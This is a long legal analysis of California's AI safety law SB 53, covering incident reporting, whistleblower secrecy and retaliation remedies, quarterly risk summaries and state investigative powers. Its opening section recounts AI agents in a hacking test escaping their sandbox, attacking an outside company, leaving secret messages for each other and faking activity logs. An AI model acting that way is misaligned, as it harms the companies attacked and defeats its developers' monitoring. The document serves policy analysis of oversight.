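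KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI announced its models' role on July 21. A spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, so officials learned of the hack, but not because of SB 53.

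On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is fairly clear for the three kinds of critical safety incident that require actual harm, because there is no sign that anyone was hurt and the financial damage was far below $1 billion.

It is much less clear whether the hack fell under the remaining kind, in which a model deceives its own developer. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found where these messages were kept and that 700 joined the attack. Faking logs looks very much like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring.

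SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could reply that hackers normally cover their tracks, so a hacking test without safeguards encourages concealment, but a test can encourage concealment without being designed to elicit it.

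The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the state has a better case on this point. As far as anyone has shown, the agents caused only a tiny fraction of $1 billion in damage. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the test conditions were not representative of how the company normally deploys its models, according to CalMatters' transcript.

But SB 53 counts risks from a model's development as well as its deployment. Agents that can attack an outside company for days and falsify the record of what they did could plausibly do far more damage to a bank or a power company. There was a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report, though a court might well have agreed with Cal OES.

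Public discussion has largely overlooked this argument. Both KQED and the California Assembly's paper describe the reporting duty as if it covered only injuries and enormous losses, not deception. Snow testified before METR's findings came out in late August. OpenAI avoided the question at the hearing. Lindsay said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" and offered to follow up once the company had finished its investigation.

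The state would not have learned of the break-in much sooner than the public from a report about that incident alone. Fifteen days from July 9 was July 24, three days after OpenAI's announcement. An earlier report might have been more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, though it is not clear what the company understood then. If its staff already knew that agents were deceiving them, and if such deception had to be reported, Cal OES could have had a report weeks before the attack.

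An employee with reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was hiding a reportable incident could have told the Attorney General and kept her protection, even if officials later decided the incident was not reportable.

Officials and legislators disagree about whether the definition needs to change. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason to exclude a stolen password, but a weak reason to exclude models that attack another company on their own. The Legislature's findings in SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that led to the act.

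Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. Wiener told KQED shortly after the hack that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident.

Constantin reports that OpenAI proposes extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The second change would do more, since SB 53 already covers unreleased frontier models. The hack fell outside most of the definition because it caused no deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

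Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the hearing that the company reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar incident, and in September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local writes that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The public knows about them only because the companies chose to investigate and disclose them, or because journalists found out.

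### The annual reports

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report annually on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General on the covered employee reports that office has reviewed. Both agencies must anonymize and aggregate the information and send their reports to the Legislature and the governor. The reports must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General's report must also protect the confidentiality of covered employees.

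No count of either kind of report appears to be public yet, and the Cal OES page gives none. Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that handled the bill, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. If she did not know, outsiders have little chance of finding out before the first annual reports.

Even then, the numbers may be incomplete. Cal OES is only required to count critical safety incidents that it has reviewed, so it can omit public reports that nobody opened and events, such as the Hugging Face hack, that it thinks fell short of the definition. If it reports no incidents for 2026, the year may still not have been safe. The Attorney General's figures can omit reports made by engineers outside the safety team under the general whistleblower law. Because SB 53 covers so few companies, officials may also have to keep the details vague to avoid identifying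 the company or employee a report concerns.

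## Who may see a report and what protects its author

Two kinds of rules protect an insider who warns the state. Secrecy rules can keep her company from learning who she is, and retaliation rules let her sue if it finds out and punishes her. The secrecy rules come from several statutes, most much older than SB 53, and each stops only some of the people who might want to read her report from seeing it.

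### Public records requests

Without an exemption, anyone, including the accused company, could request an employee's report under the California Public Records Act. SB 53 exempts covered employee reports. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify new limits on public access, so legislators added a finding to the act. In the text that AGORA reproduces, they justified the exemption on the grounds that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but did not mention the danger to the employee.

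The exemption applies to reports under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. An engineer outside the safety team who reports the same facts under the general whistleblower law can't rely on it but probably doesn't need it, because section 7923.600 of the Government Code separately exempts complaints to the Attorney General and Cal OES.

A more serious weakness is that an exemption allows officials to refuse a request but doesn't forbid them to release a report. It also doesn't settle what happens when someone in a lawsuit demands the same document. In the California Court of Appeal's *Marylander v. Superior Court* (2000), the defendant in a misrepresentation suit wanted documents from a state health planning office, which relied on a public records exemption for the governor's correspondence. The court held that this exemption did not control the case and that the trial judge had to weigh the need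 to keep the documents confidential against the defendant's interest in seeing them.

### Confidence at the hotline

According to Public.Law, the hotline law requires the names of both the caller and the employer to be kept confidential during the initial review. This requirement covers only information disclosed through the hotline, so it does not clearly apply to an employee who writes a letter.

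The Attorney General's office has read this rule more broadly than its wording supports. In *What, If Anything, Is The Attorney General's Office Hiding?* (2015), Bishop, who writes about California corporate law, describes asking the office for information about the hotline. The office refused, citing the duty of confidence but omitting the reference to the initial review. It had earlier refused to release even the number of calls, then relented. Bishop is right that the duty ends with the initial review, and he adds that later enforcement may require disclosure. The episode suggests that the office prefers to keep hotline information secret, which is good for callers, but a future Attorney General could decide otherwise.

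Sophie Luskin complained in Tech Policy Press that SB 53 mentions the confidentiality of covered employees only in its rules for the Attorney General's annual report. That is true of SB 53 itself, but the older law also temporarily protects employees who use the hotline.

### Privileges in court

Once a lawsuit begins, two privileges in the Evidence Code matter most. A privilege is a right to withhold evidence that a court could otherwise demand.

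The informer privilege in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1041* lets a public agency refuse to identify a person who reported a violation of law in confidence. If a state or federal statute forbids disclosure, the agency can refuse. Otherwise, a judge must decide whether the need to keep the name secret outweighs the need to disclose it in the interest of justice. The judge may not consider the state's interest in winning the case.

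Only the state can claim the privilege, so if the Attorney General's office chooses not to, the employee can't claim it for herself. The privilege also covers only reports of a violation, so an employee who warned of a catastrophic danger without alleging that anyone broke the law would probably fall outside it. She might have to rely on the privilege for official information, in Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1040*, which covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence and that hasn't been made public. Only the state can claim that privilege too, and a judge applies a similar balancing test to it.

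Both privileges depend on the report being made in confidence, so an employee should ask in it for confidentiality. If she has good reason to think the company has also broken a rule, she should say so.

The informer privilege protects an informer's name more reliably than the contents of her report. vLex's *Chapter 4*, part of a legal treatise, explains that the privilege covers what an informer said only if it would tend to reveal who she is. The California Supreme Court noted in an older case that authorities disagreed about whether the common-law privilege covered the contents at all. An AI insider has a good argument that the privilege covers the contents of her report, because often only a handful of people could have written a detailed account of an unreleased model.

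The state can lose part of a criminal case by keeping the name of a report's author secret. Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011) reproduces section 1042 of the Evidence Code, under which a judge in a criminal case who upholds the state's claim of privilege must make whatever finding against the state the law requires on the issue the withheld information concerns. Suppose prosecutors charge an executive with directing a model to hack a rival, and the employee who reported it is the only witness to the order. The prosecutors may have to choose between naming her and losing that part of the case. The rule doesn't apply to the fines in SB 53, which are civil.

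In *Who is a "Whistleblower"?*, an archived web page, California's utilities commission warns informants that its staff do not have final control over whether an informant's identity is disclosed, because a court could decide that disclosure is in the public interest. The Attorney General could usefully give AI employees the same warning.

### Material obtained by subpoena

California's strictest secrecy rule covers private material that officials obtain by subpoena. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 11183*, an official who improperly divulges it commits a misdemeanor and can no longer act in any official capacity in the department. Lockyer and Stone (2004), in *Opinion No. 04-401*, a formal opinion of the Attorney General's office, concluded that the public records law does not require the release of such material, in that case a private check that the state's campaign finance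 regulator had subpoenaed. The office's lawyers maintained this view in the California Attorney General's *Return to Order to Show Cause* (2023), where they argued that the section makes confidentiality mandatory.

In practice, section 11183 protects the company more than the employee. An official who leaked a company's subpoenaed emails could face prosecution under it. The section would not apply if the official leaked the name of an employee who had written to the Attorney General voluntarily, because nobody had subpoenaed her letter. An employee with documents to hand over might therefore ask the state to subpoena them from her.

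The secrecy of subpoenaed material also has exceptions. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* lets officials share evidence of unlawful activity with other prosecutors and enforcement agencies, including those of other states, if the recipients agree to keep it confidential. It also lets them present the evidence in court, where it may become public.

The state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack shows how much a complaint can reveal. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* discloses that OpenAI told the office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also quotes a warning from "current and former employees" about loss of control, without naming them in that passage. They may have made the warning publicly, so the passage is not evidence that anyone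 used the hotline. But the state could quote a confidential report in the same way, and a company might recognize an employee from a single sentence.

### Sending a report to other officials

The Attorney General and Cal OES may each send covered employee reports and critical safety incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity, according to Counsel Stack. This list does not include the employee's identity, although the Attorney General must protect that identity in the annual report.

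This omission is strange because the annual report contains only anonymized totals, while an agency can forward an employee's whole report with her name in it. An official could argue that exposing whistleblowers harms public safety by discouraging others from coming forward. That reading is sensible, but it would only require the official to consider the risk. SB 53 does not require the agencies to remove names, tell the employee where her report has gone, or get a promise of confidentiality from the recipient.

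The recipients also have their own disclosure rules. SB 53 exempts reports only from the California Public Records Act, which does not govern federal agencies, so a federal official who wanted to withhold a report would need a basis in federal law. The Legislature has separate rules for its own records. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for records of who had influenced SB 53, the Senate Rules Committee withheld some under an exemption that permits withholding but doesn't require it. The committee could presumably choose to release an employee's report.

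Forwarding a report can help, since a federal agency may be better able to judge a warning about a biological weapon, and legislators can fix a gap in the law. But it is risky for an employee who reports a power grab by her company's leaders. If the chief executive has allies in Washington, forwarding the report there might alert the people the employee accuses. She can't veto this, but she can explain the danger in the report and ask the Attorney General to contact her before sharing it.

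### How a company can work out who reported

A company can identify a report's author without seeing the report. When the evaluator finds a model secretly trained to favor the chief executive, perhaps four people have seen the test results, and the company probably has a record of who opened them. If she complained to her manager the week before she reported, that may be enough to identify her.

The state can also expose the report's author by investigating. If the Attorney General demands all records of a particular training run, the company learns that someone has told the state about it. A request for records of every training run over six months would reveal less, but it would produce more documents and give the company more grounds to object.

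In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack and related events. The subpoena demands the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern*. Much of the subpoena's wording comes from a letter in which 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to ensure that no staff suffered for "protected whistleblowing activity".

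Alabama may simply want to find witnesses. But OpenAI would first have to compile a list of its internal critics, including any who had also secretly gone to a government agency, and its lawyers would then have that list. California's investigators could avoid this by asking for the concerns without the names, then seeking particular names only if needed.

A lawsuit can also expose the report's author through discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. If the state sues a company, the company can ask what its accusers said. To withhold that information, the state must claim a privilege, which the judge may reject. If the state needs the employee to testify, it can't keep her anonymous for long.

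Complete anonymity would avoid some of these problems, but it makes a report less useful. The utilities commission warns that its staff may struggle to pursue a report with little detail if the author left no contact information. Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove, because the employee has to connect her punishment to her report, and the company will say it never knew about the report.

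### Remedies for retaliation

A covered employee can sue if her company punishes her for a protected report. She must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment (a preponderance of the evidence). The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps her a good deal, because companies rarely put in writing that they fired someone for reporting to the state.

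She can also ask the superior court for an injunction while the case continues, for example to stop the company from firing her. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. In deciding whether temporary relief is just, it must consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to speak up. An appeal often suspends a trial court's order, but SB 53 keeps this kind of injunction in force during an appeal. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct, and it will probably look for grounds to do so.

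If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig tells employers that covered employees may also pursue damages for any harm they suffer, but Luskin says the statute doesn't provide for damages. Luskin's reading is closer to the text of SB 53, which doesn't mention damages or back pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 27, 2025 version also listed only injunctions and attorney's fees as remedies for an employee who wins.

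The dispute matters less than it seems because SB 53 lets an employee combine its remedies with those of other laws, so an employee who reported a violation can also sue under the general whistleblower law. That law may require her employer to reinstate her and pay lost wages and civil penalties, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. Shouse Law Group, a California law firm, puts the penalty at up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer. Lost wages and equity could be worth far more.

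| Question | SB 53 | General whistleblower law |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company prove? | Legitimate reasons, by clear and convincing evidence | The same |
| Can she recover lost pay? | Unclear | Yes |
| Is there a penalty for retaliation? | None specified | Up to $10,000 |
| Can she get an early injunction? | Yes | Yes, on similar terms |
| Does it cover retaliation based only on suspicion? | Unclear | Yes |

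The last row could matter to someone who has not reported anything. SB 53 forbids retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information. The general law also protects an employee whose employer believes she has reported a violation or might do so. If a chief executive fires the whole evaluation team on the assumption that one member reported a violation, the members who reported nothing have a better claim under the general law than under SB 53.

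An employee who reported only a danger has no claim under the general law, so uncertainty about damages hurts her most. If she were fired, she could still sue on the ground that the firing violated public policy, and argue that SB 53 itself establishes that policy. The argument seems strong, but no court appears to have ruled on it.

Losing equity is another worry, because equity can make up much of an AI researcher's wealth. The Public Press reports that William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff stood to lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticize the company. The newspaper notes that SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks. But a contract that took away a covered employee's equity for making a protected report to the Attorney General would probably violate the law's ban on contracts that prevent disclosure. The ban might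 not cover a contract that punished her for criticizing the company in public.

Luskin adds that SB 53 sets no deadline for suing and permits arbitration agreements, which can move a dispute from a public court to a private arbitrator. The federal whistleblower bill she prefers would void those agreements.

### Who can enforce the retaliation rules

The employee herself is the main enforcer of SB 53's protections against retaliation. Only the Attorney General can seek the law's fines of up to $1 million, and they cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's violations of its own framework, but not retaliation. A large developer can therefore face a much bigger fine for failing to publish a document than SB 53 provides for firing the person who reported the failure.

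The Attorney General could probably also sue the employer under the Unfair Competition Law for an injunction and penalties, because retaliation that violates the Labor Code is an unlawful business practice. The office has no duty to sue, and any penalties would not compensate the employee.

The state's Labor Commissioner, who enforces employment law, can also take up retaliation cases. The commissioner brought *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that the general law protects a report even if the recipient already knows about the violation. An employee is therefore still protected under that law if she tells the Attorney General something another insider has already reported. SB 53 refers to administrative proceedings and to one of the commissioner's review procedures, which suggests that the commissioner can handle SB 53 retaliation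 cases too.

Employees who make a report will often have further contact with investigators. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, lists assisting in an investigation among the activities that SB 53 protects. The statute refers only to disclosing information, but answering an investigator's questions would normally count as disclosure.

### Court cases in 2026

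No court appears to have interpreted SB 53's retaliation section yet. The closest case from a frontier AI company is a lawsuit by Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, against xAI and its owner, SpaceX. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) on June 9. It alleges that xAI fired him on September 15, 2025, for raising safety concerns. Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after the firing, so Kim sues under the general whistleblower law and brings several related claims.

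According to the complaint, which gives only his side, he warned managers that xAI's model Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that it discriminated against some racial groups. He moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025, sent the legal department a report on discrimination in August and planned to present his work to the company's leaders in the week he lost his job. He also alleges that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who dismissed him, had called AI safety "useless" and gave shifting reasons for firing him.

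The complaint shows why an employee might want SB 53. The plaintiff fears that a chatbot will help someone make anthrax, but the general law covers his warnings about weapons only if he connects them to a suspected violation. His lawyers therefore argue that Grok's answers could implicate a federal law against distributing information about weapons to people who intend violence. Under SB 53, a covered employee could report the danger directly, though she would need reasonable cause to believe that it met the law's high threshold. The plaintiff's complaints about racial bias would probably still depend on other laws.

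The plaintiff in the xAI case seeks lost and future pay, damages for emotional distress and punitive damages, none of which is mentioned in SB 53. He alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He did not go to court until almost nine months after he lost his job, so an early injunction could be valuable to someone in his position.

Two federal rulings in 2026 suggest that California law may be more useful than federal law to people who report safety problems. In March, a judge in California dismissed, for now, a claim by WhatsApp's former head of security that Meta had fired him for reporting weak cybersecurity. Gina Kim reported in Law360 (*Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026) that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect his reports because they did not concern internal accounting controls. The trade associations opposed to SB 53 had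 cited that act as existing protection.

In the other case, a roadside assistance specialist for driverless vehicles lost his job at Transdev Alternative Services after telling his supervisor about a dangerous street takeover. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reported in June that the court refused to decide his California whistleblower claims in the company's favor without a trial. The court found genuine disputes about whether the law protected his report and whether the company's stated reasons were a pretext. He has not won yet, but his case has gone further than the WhatsApp executive's did.

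## Quarterly risk summaries as a check on an insider's claim

An insider's report is one person's account, and her company will often deny it. Before the Attorney General spends months investigating, it would help to compare the insider's report with what the company has already told the state. The obvious document to use is the internal-use summary that large frontier developers must regularly send to Cal OES, but SB 53 does not clearly let the Attorney General see it.

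### What a company must send

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. The enacted text in AGORA does not define "reasonable" or require Cal OES to approve the schedule. If a company chose to report every six months, officials who thought that too slow would have to persuade the Attorney General to challenge it in court.

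SB 53 exempts the summaries from the public records law but does not clearly exempt the letter in which a company sets its schedule. A journalist could ask Cal OES for that letter, though the office might refuse for another reason.

The act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a company has no express duty to name the model, say when staff began using it, or explain who used it and why. Cal OES quotes the provision on its web page but gives no template. The company keeps the assessment and sends the state only a summary, so the Carnegie Endowment (2025) overstated the duty when it described companies as having to send an assessment of these risks.

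According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to the bill replaced public disclosure of internal-use assessments with confidential summaries and removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. An auditor could have compared a summary with the company's records without waiting for an insider to come forward.

Cal OES has no duty to review the summaries. The annual reports to the Legislature don't have to mention them either, so legislators may not learn whether companies are sending them. A developer that follows a designated federal standard for incident reporting must still send the summaries, because the duty to send them is in a different section of the act.

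### How a summary could test an allegation

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they are public, so the ban covers the summaries. If a summary contradicts an insider's account and the summary is wrong, the company may have broken the law by sending it.

Quarterly summaries are particularly useful against leaders who are misusing a model. These leaders can decline interviews, but they must send the state a summary of an assessment the company has made. To hide their project from the state, they may have to leave it out of the summary or lie about it.

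Officials can best check an insider's report against the quarterly summaries when it gives concrete facts, such as which model staff used, when they started using it, who had access and whether anyone reviewed the risks first. If the insider says only that her company is reckless, officials probably can't use a summary to confirm or refute it.

An omission is harder to interpret than a contradiction. If the company assessed a model and left it out of its summaries, it has probably failed to send a document that SB 53 requires. If it never assessed the model, there was nothing to summarize, but it may have violated its frontier AI framework. Officials can't tell from the summary alone which of these happened, so they would need the company's internal records. SB 53 doesn't expressly require a company to keep those records. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a company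 redacts from documents it publishes.

An omission can also make the rest of a summary misleading. A company that describes three low-risk models in detail and leaves out a fourth, much more dangerous one gives Cal OES a false picture even if every sentence is true.

A summary that supports the insider's claim is also valuable. If the company confirms that the chief executive's staff had access to an unreleased model from a certain date, investigators no longer have to prove that access and can focus on what the staff did with the model.

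### What a company can leave out

The company largely decides what it will assess, because it writes its own framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about these risks. A company that did this would have very little to report in its quarterly summaries.

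The act doesn't define "extensively" either. Use by three people in a chief executive's office may not count as extensive, although with a powerful model and no supervision they could do a great deal of harm.

Misuse by a company's leaders is especially easy to leave out of a summary. A summary need only cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and the statutory definition of that term excludes most power grabs. SB 53's list of what a framework must cover gives only one example of a risk from internal use, which is a model circumventing oversight, and does not mention a person doing so. A company could therefore assess its internal use carefully and summarize the results honestly without mentioning what its chief executive is doing, unless its framework treats that as a catastrophic risk.

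### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its framework under SB 53, covers released models and, "in some cases," internal ones. The internal cases concern risks from circumventing oversight mechanisms. This looks narrower than the law, which requires the company's approach to catastrophic risk from internal use in general and mentions circumvention only as an example. The framework does not mention the summaries for Cal OES.

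OpenAI lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines none of them as misuse by the company's leaders. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since it includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, and does not exclude campaigns by OpenAI's own executives. But the company calls its approach to this risk exploratory and prefers to address it by monitoring models after release. An executive who used an unreleased model to influence an election would probably fall outside any assessment the framework requires.

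OpenAI's security commitments may be more useful to an insider. The framework lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the controls on access to unreleased model weights, and describes internal monitoring for anomalous activity. An employee who knew an executive had bypassed the approvals could point to that commitment, and investigators would know which logs to ask for.

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its Frontier Compliance Framework would be its framework under SB 53. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, a page on its website, adds harmful manipulation, but neither lists misuse by leaders.

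Anthropic gives more detail about internal use in a separate policy that it calls voluntary, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on February 24 leaves SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to other compliance documents. An employee who shows that Anthropic broke this policy has therefore not shown that it broke its SB 53 framework. But the ban on false statements applies to anything the company says about catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary report.

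Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy's February version covered internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. By July, Anthropic had changed the test so that an internal model must pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. Those risks must come from serious misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. Models that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualify, but a model that a few executives use for their own purposes might not.

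Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model meets this test. The 30 days start when the company makes this decision about risk, so a model could be in use for months before then.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report, which is a weakness if an insider accuses the chief executive. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, receive the report and the internal feedback on it, and the trust can request an outside review. Many employees also see the unredacted report, so they could notice if something is missing.

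Anthropic recognizes the danger from leaders. For very advanced AI, it recommends controls to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around a company's usage rules. But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behavior by insiders. An investigator could learn much more from such logs than from a summary.

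The public reports have focused on what models might do by themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to the company's log for the policy (Anthropic, 2023). The report came from a requirement to examine the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

A framework would be more useful to insiders if it named the events that require an assessment. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws partly on SB 53, commits an imaginary developer to at least a light evaluation before the developer gives new teams access to a model or uses it to run significant internal operations. If a chief executive's office got a model without that evaluation, an employee could easily identify the breach. The August 2025 version also listed concentration of power among the risks a developer might review,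 but the corresponding passage in the November version does not.

### Whether the Attorney General can see the summaries

Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to the summaries to personnel with a specific need to know. A separate provision lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident reports and covered employee reports to other state agencies, but it does not mention the summaries. The omission may be deliberate, because the next provision, which exempts documents from the public records law, lists the summaries along with both kinds of report.

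The Attorney General has good grounds to reply that the provision permits agencies to share two kinds of report but doesn't forbid them to share a third. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel" without requiring that they work for Cal OES, and a state lawyer investigating a false summary needs to read it. Only the Attorney General can sue over a false summary, so withholding the summaries from that office would also make the rule against false ones very hard to enforce.

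These arguments should be enough when the Attorney General requests a particular summary for an investigation, but they are weaker for a routine request for every summary. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of request, and the two agencies could avoid a dispute by agreeing in writing on how to handle them.

The Attorney General could also send the insider's report to Cal OES, which the act clearly allows, and ask its staff to compare it with the company's risk summary. Removing her name first would be safer, as would sending only a question, such as whether the company has mentioned a certain model. Cal OES would still have to decide whether it could answer, because even a yes or no reveals something about the summary.

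The Attorney General could also get the summary from the company, by request or by investigative subpoena. She or he could then demand the full assessment as well, which would be much better evidence, but the company would learn of the investigation. Alternatively, an employee who helped write the summary could tell the Attorney General what is in it. SB 53 would protect her if she was a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the summary was false.

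When a company uses its AI models internally, the "trust but verify" approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe therefore depends on the agency that has the company's statements cooperating with the agency that has the insider's evidence.

### An example from February to May

Suppose a large developer's framework requires a safety review before any team uses an unreleased model. On February 2, 2026, the chief executive's staff secretly begin using an unreleased model, without a review, to look for weaknesses in rivals' computer systems. On April 1 the company tells Cal OES in a summary that staff used two unreleased models in the first quarter, both after a full review. On May 11 a safety evaluator tells the Attorney General about the third model.

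| Date | What Cal OES can infer | What the Attorney General can infer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Nothing, because the company has no duty to announce internal use | Nothing |
| April 1 | The company appears to be following its framework | Nothing, without access to the summary |
| May 11 | Still nothing wrong, unless somebody passes on the allegation | The company broke its framework if the evaluator is right, but it may or may not have misled the state |

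If the agencies compare their information, they will find that the company reported two models and the evaluator counted three. The discrepancy is a strong lead because it is specific and the company's access records should show which count is right.

The records might show who used the model without showing why, or whether the chief executive ordered it. It would also remain unknown whether her staff had attacked a rival or only made plans. If the people who wrote the summary didn't know about the third model, the company would probably claim that it made the statement in good faith, and a court would have to decide whether the chief executive's knowledge counts as the company's.

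The lead would be much weaker if the company had written only that it found no significant catastrophic risk from internal use, because it could defend that judgment even after admitting that the third model existed. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their summaries vague. Cal OES could make this harder by publishing a template with fields for every model in internal use, the date its use began and the teams with access. SB 53 doesn't clearly let the office require companies to fill in these fields, but leaving them blank would draw attention.

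The company might also have chosen to report every six months, with its first summary due on July 1. The state would then have no summary in May to compare with the evaluator's report. The Attorney General could wait for the July summary, which the company would write without knowing that the state had heard about the third model. If the summary left the model out, the case against the company would be stronger, but the chief executive's staff would have had another seven weeks to use the model.

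## How the Attorney General can investigate

SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new way to gather evidence. To find out whether the evaluator is right about the third model, the office has to use powers it already holds over any business in California. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What the state needs | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Nothing | Decline to answer |
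| Investigative subpoena | An authorized inquiry and a relevant, reasonably definite demand | Object, and wait for the state to go to court |
| Court order to comply | A properly issued subpoena | Argue its objections before a judge |
| Discovery in a lawsuit | A pending case | Claim privilege or undue burden, or ask for a protective order |
| Search warrant | Probable cause, usually of a felony | Challenge the search afterward |

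### Voluntary requests

The Attorney General's easiest step is to write a letter. When OpenAI was planning to restructure, the Attorney General's office asked it to reply by January 8, 2025 with details of the plan and the value of its assets. The Markup (2025) later asked whether the company had replied, and the office declined to comment on an ongoing investigation.

A company that ignores such a letter breaks no law. If it answers, SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk applies to its answer. Officials could ask a large developer whether any team is using an unreleased model without the review its framework requires, and a false denial might itself be a violation.

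Writing to the company works badly when the accused person is the chief executive, who will probably see the letter and may approve the reply. She also learns of the state's interest before anyone has ordered her company to hand over any documents.

### Investigative subpoenas

The office's main tool is the investigative subpoena, which it can issue without suing anyone or asking a judge. The rules are in sections 11180 to 11191 of the California Government Code, which let the head of a state department investigate subjects under the department's jurisdiction and delegate the work to its officers. A subpoena can demand documents, testimony and "tangible things", according to the text of section 11181 on Public.Law. The office can also send written questions, called interrogatories.

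To get testimony from a company, the state must describe the topics with reasonable particularity. The company then chooses the people most qualified to speak about them. Investigators can also subpoena individuals by name. If a witness has left California, they can ask a court in Sacramento to order a deposition under section 11189 of the California Government Code.

The legal standard for investigating is low. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority to make the inquiry, that the demand be "not too indefinite", and that the information be reasonably relevant. Officials may investigate on suspicion, or just to assure themselves that nobody is breaking the law, so one credible report from an insider is more than enough.

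According to the same decision, a person can refuse to answer for fear of self-incrimination, but a corporation can't. An executive suspected of directing a model to hack a rival could decline to answer questions about it, but her company could not withhold its own records on that ground, even if she was the one who kept them.

The Attorney General may also be able to issue subpoenas about conduct that is dangerous but legal. In *Younger v. Jensen* (1980), the California Supreme Court enforced subpoenas against oil and gas companies. According to a later decision, *Lewis v. Younger*, the purposes the court accepted for such an investigation included reporting to legislatures and recommending new laws, as well as enforcing existing ones. If an insider can describe a catastrophic risk but not a violation, the Attorney General might have no one to sue, but could still find out whether the danger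 is real and tell the Legislature. The argument has limits, since the court divided four to three and the investigation also concerned possible antitrust violations.

### When a company refuses

Under section 11187 of the California Government Code, a company that objects to a subpoena must state its objection, and can then refuse to comply until the state asks a superior court for an order. The company might argue that the demand is too vague, too broad or irrelevant, or that the documents are privileged communications with its lawyers. Trade secrecy is a weaker objection because officials who improperly disclose subpoenaed material commit a crime.

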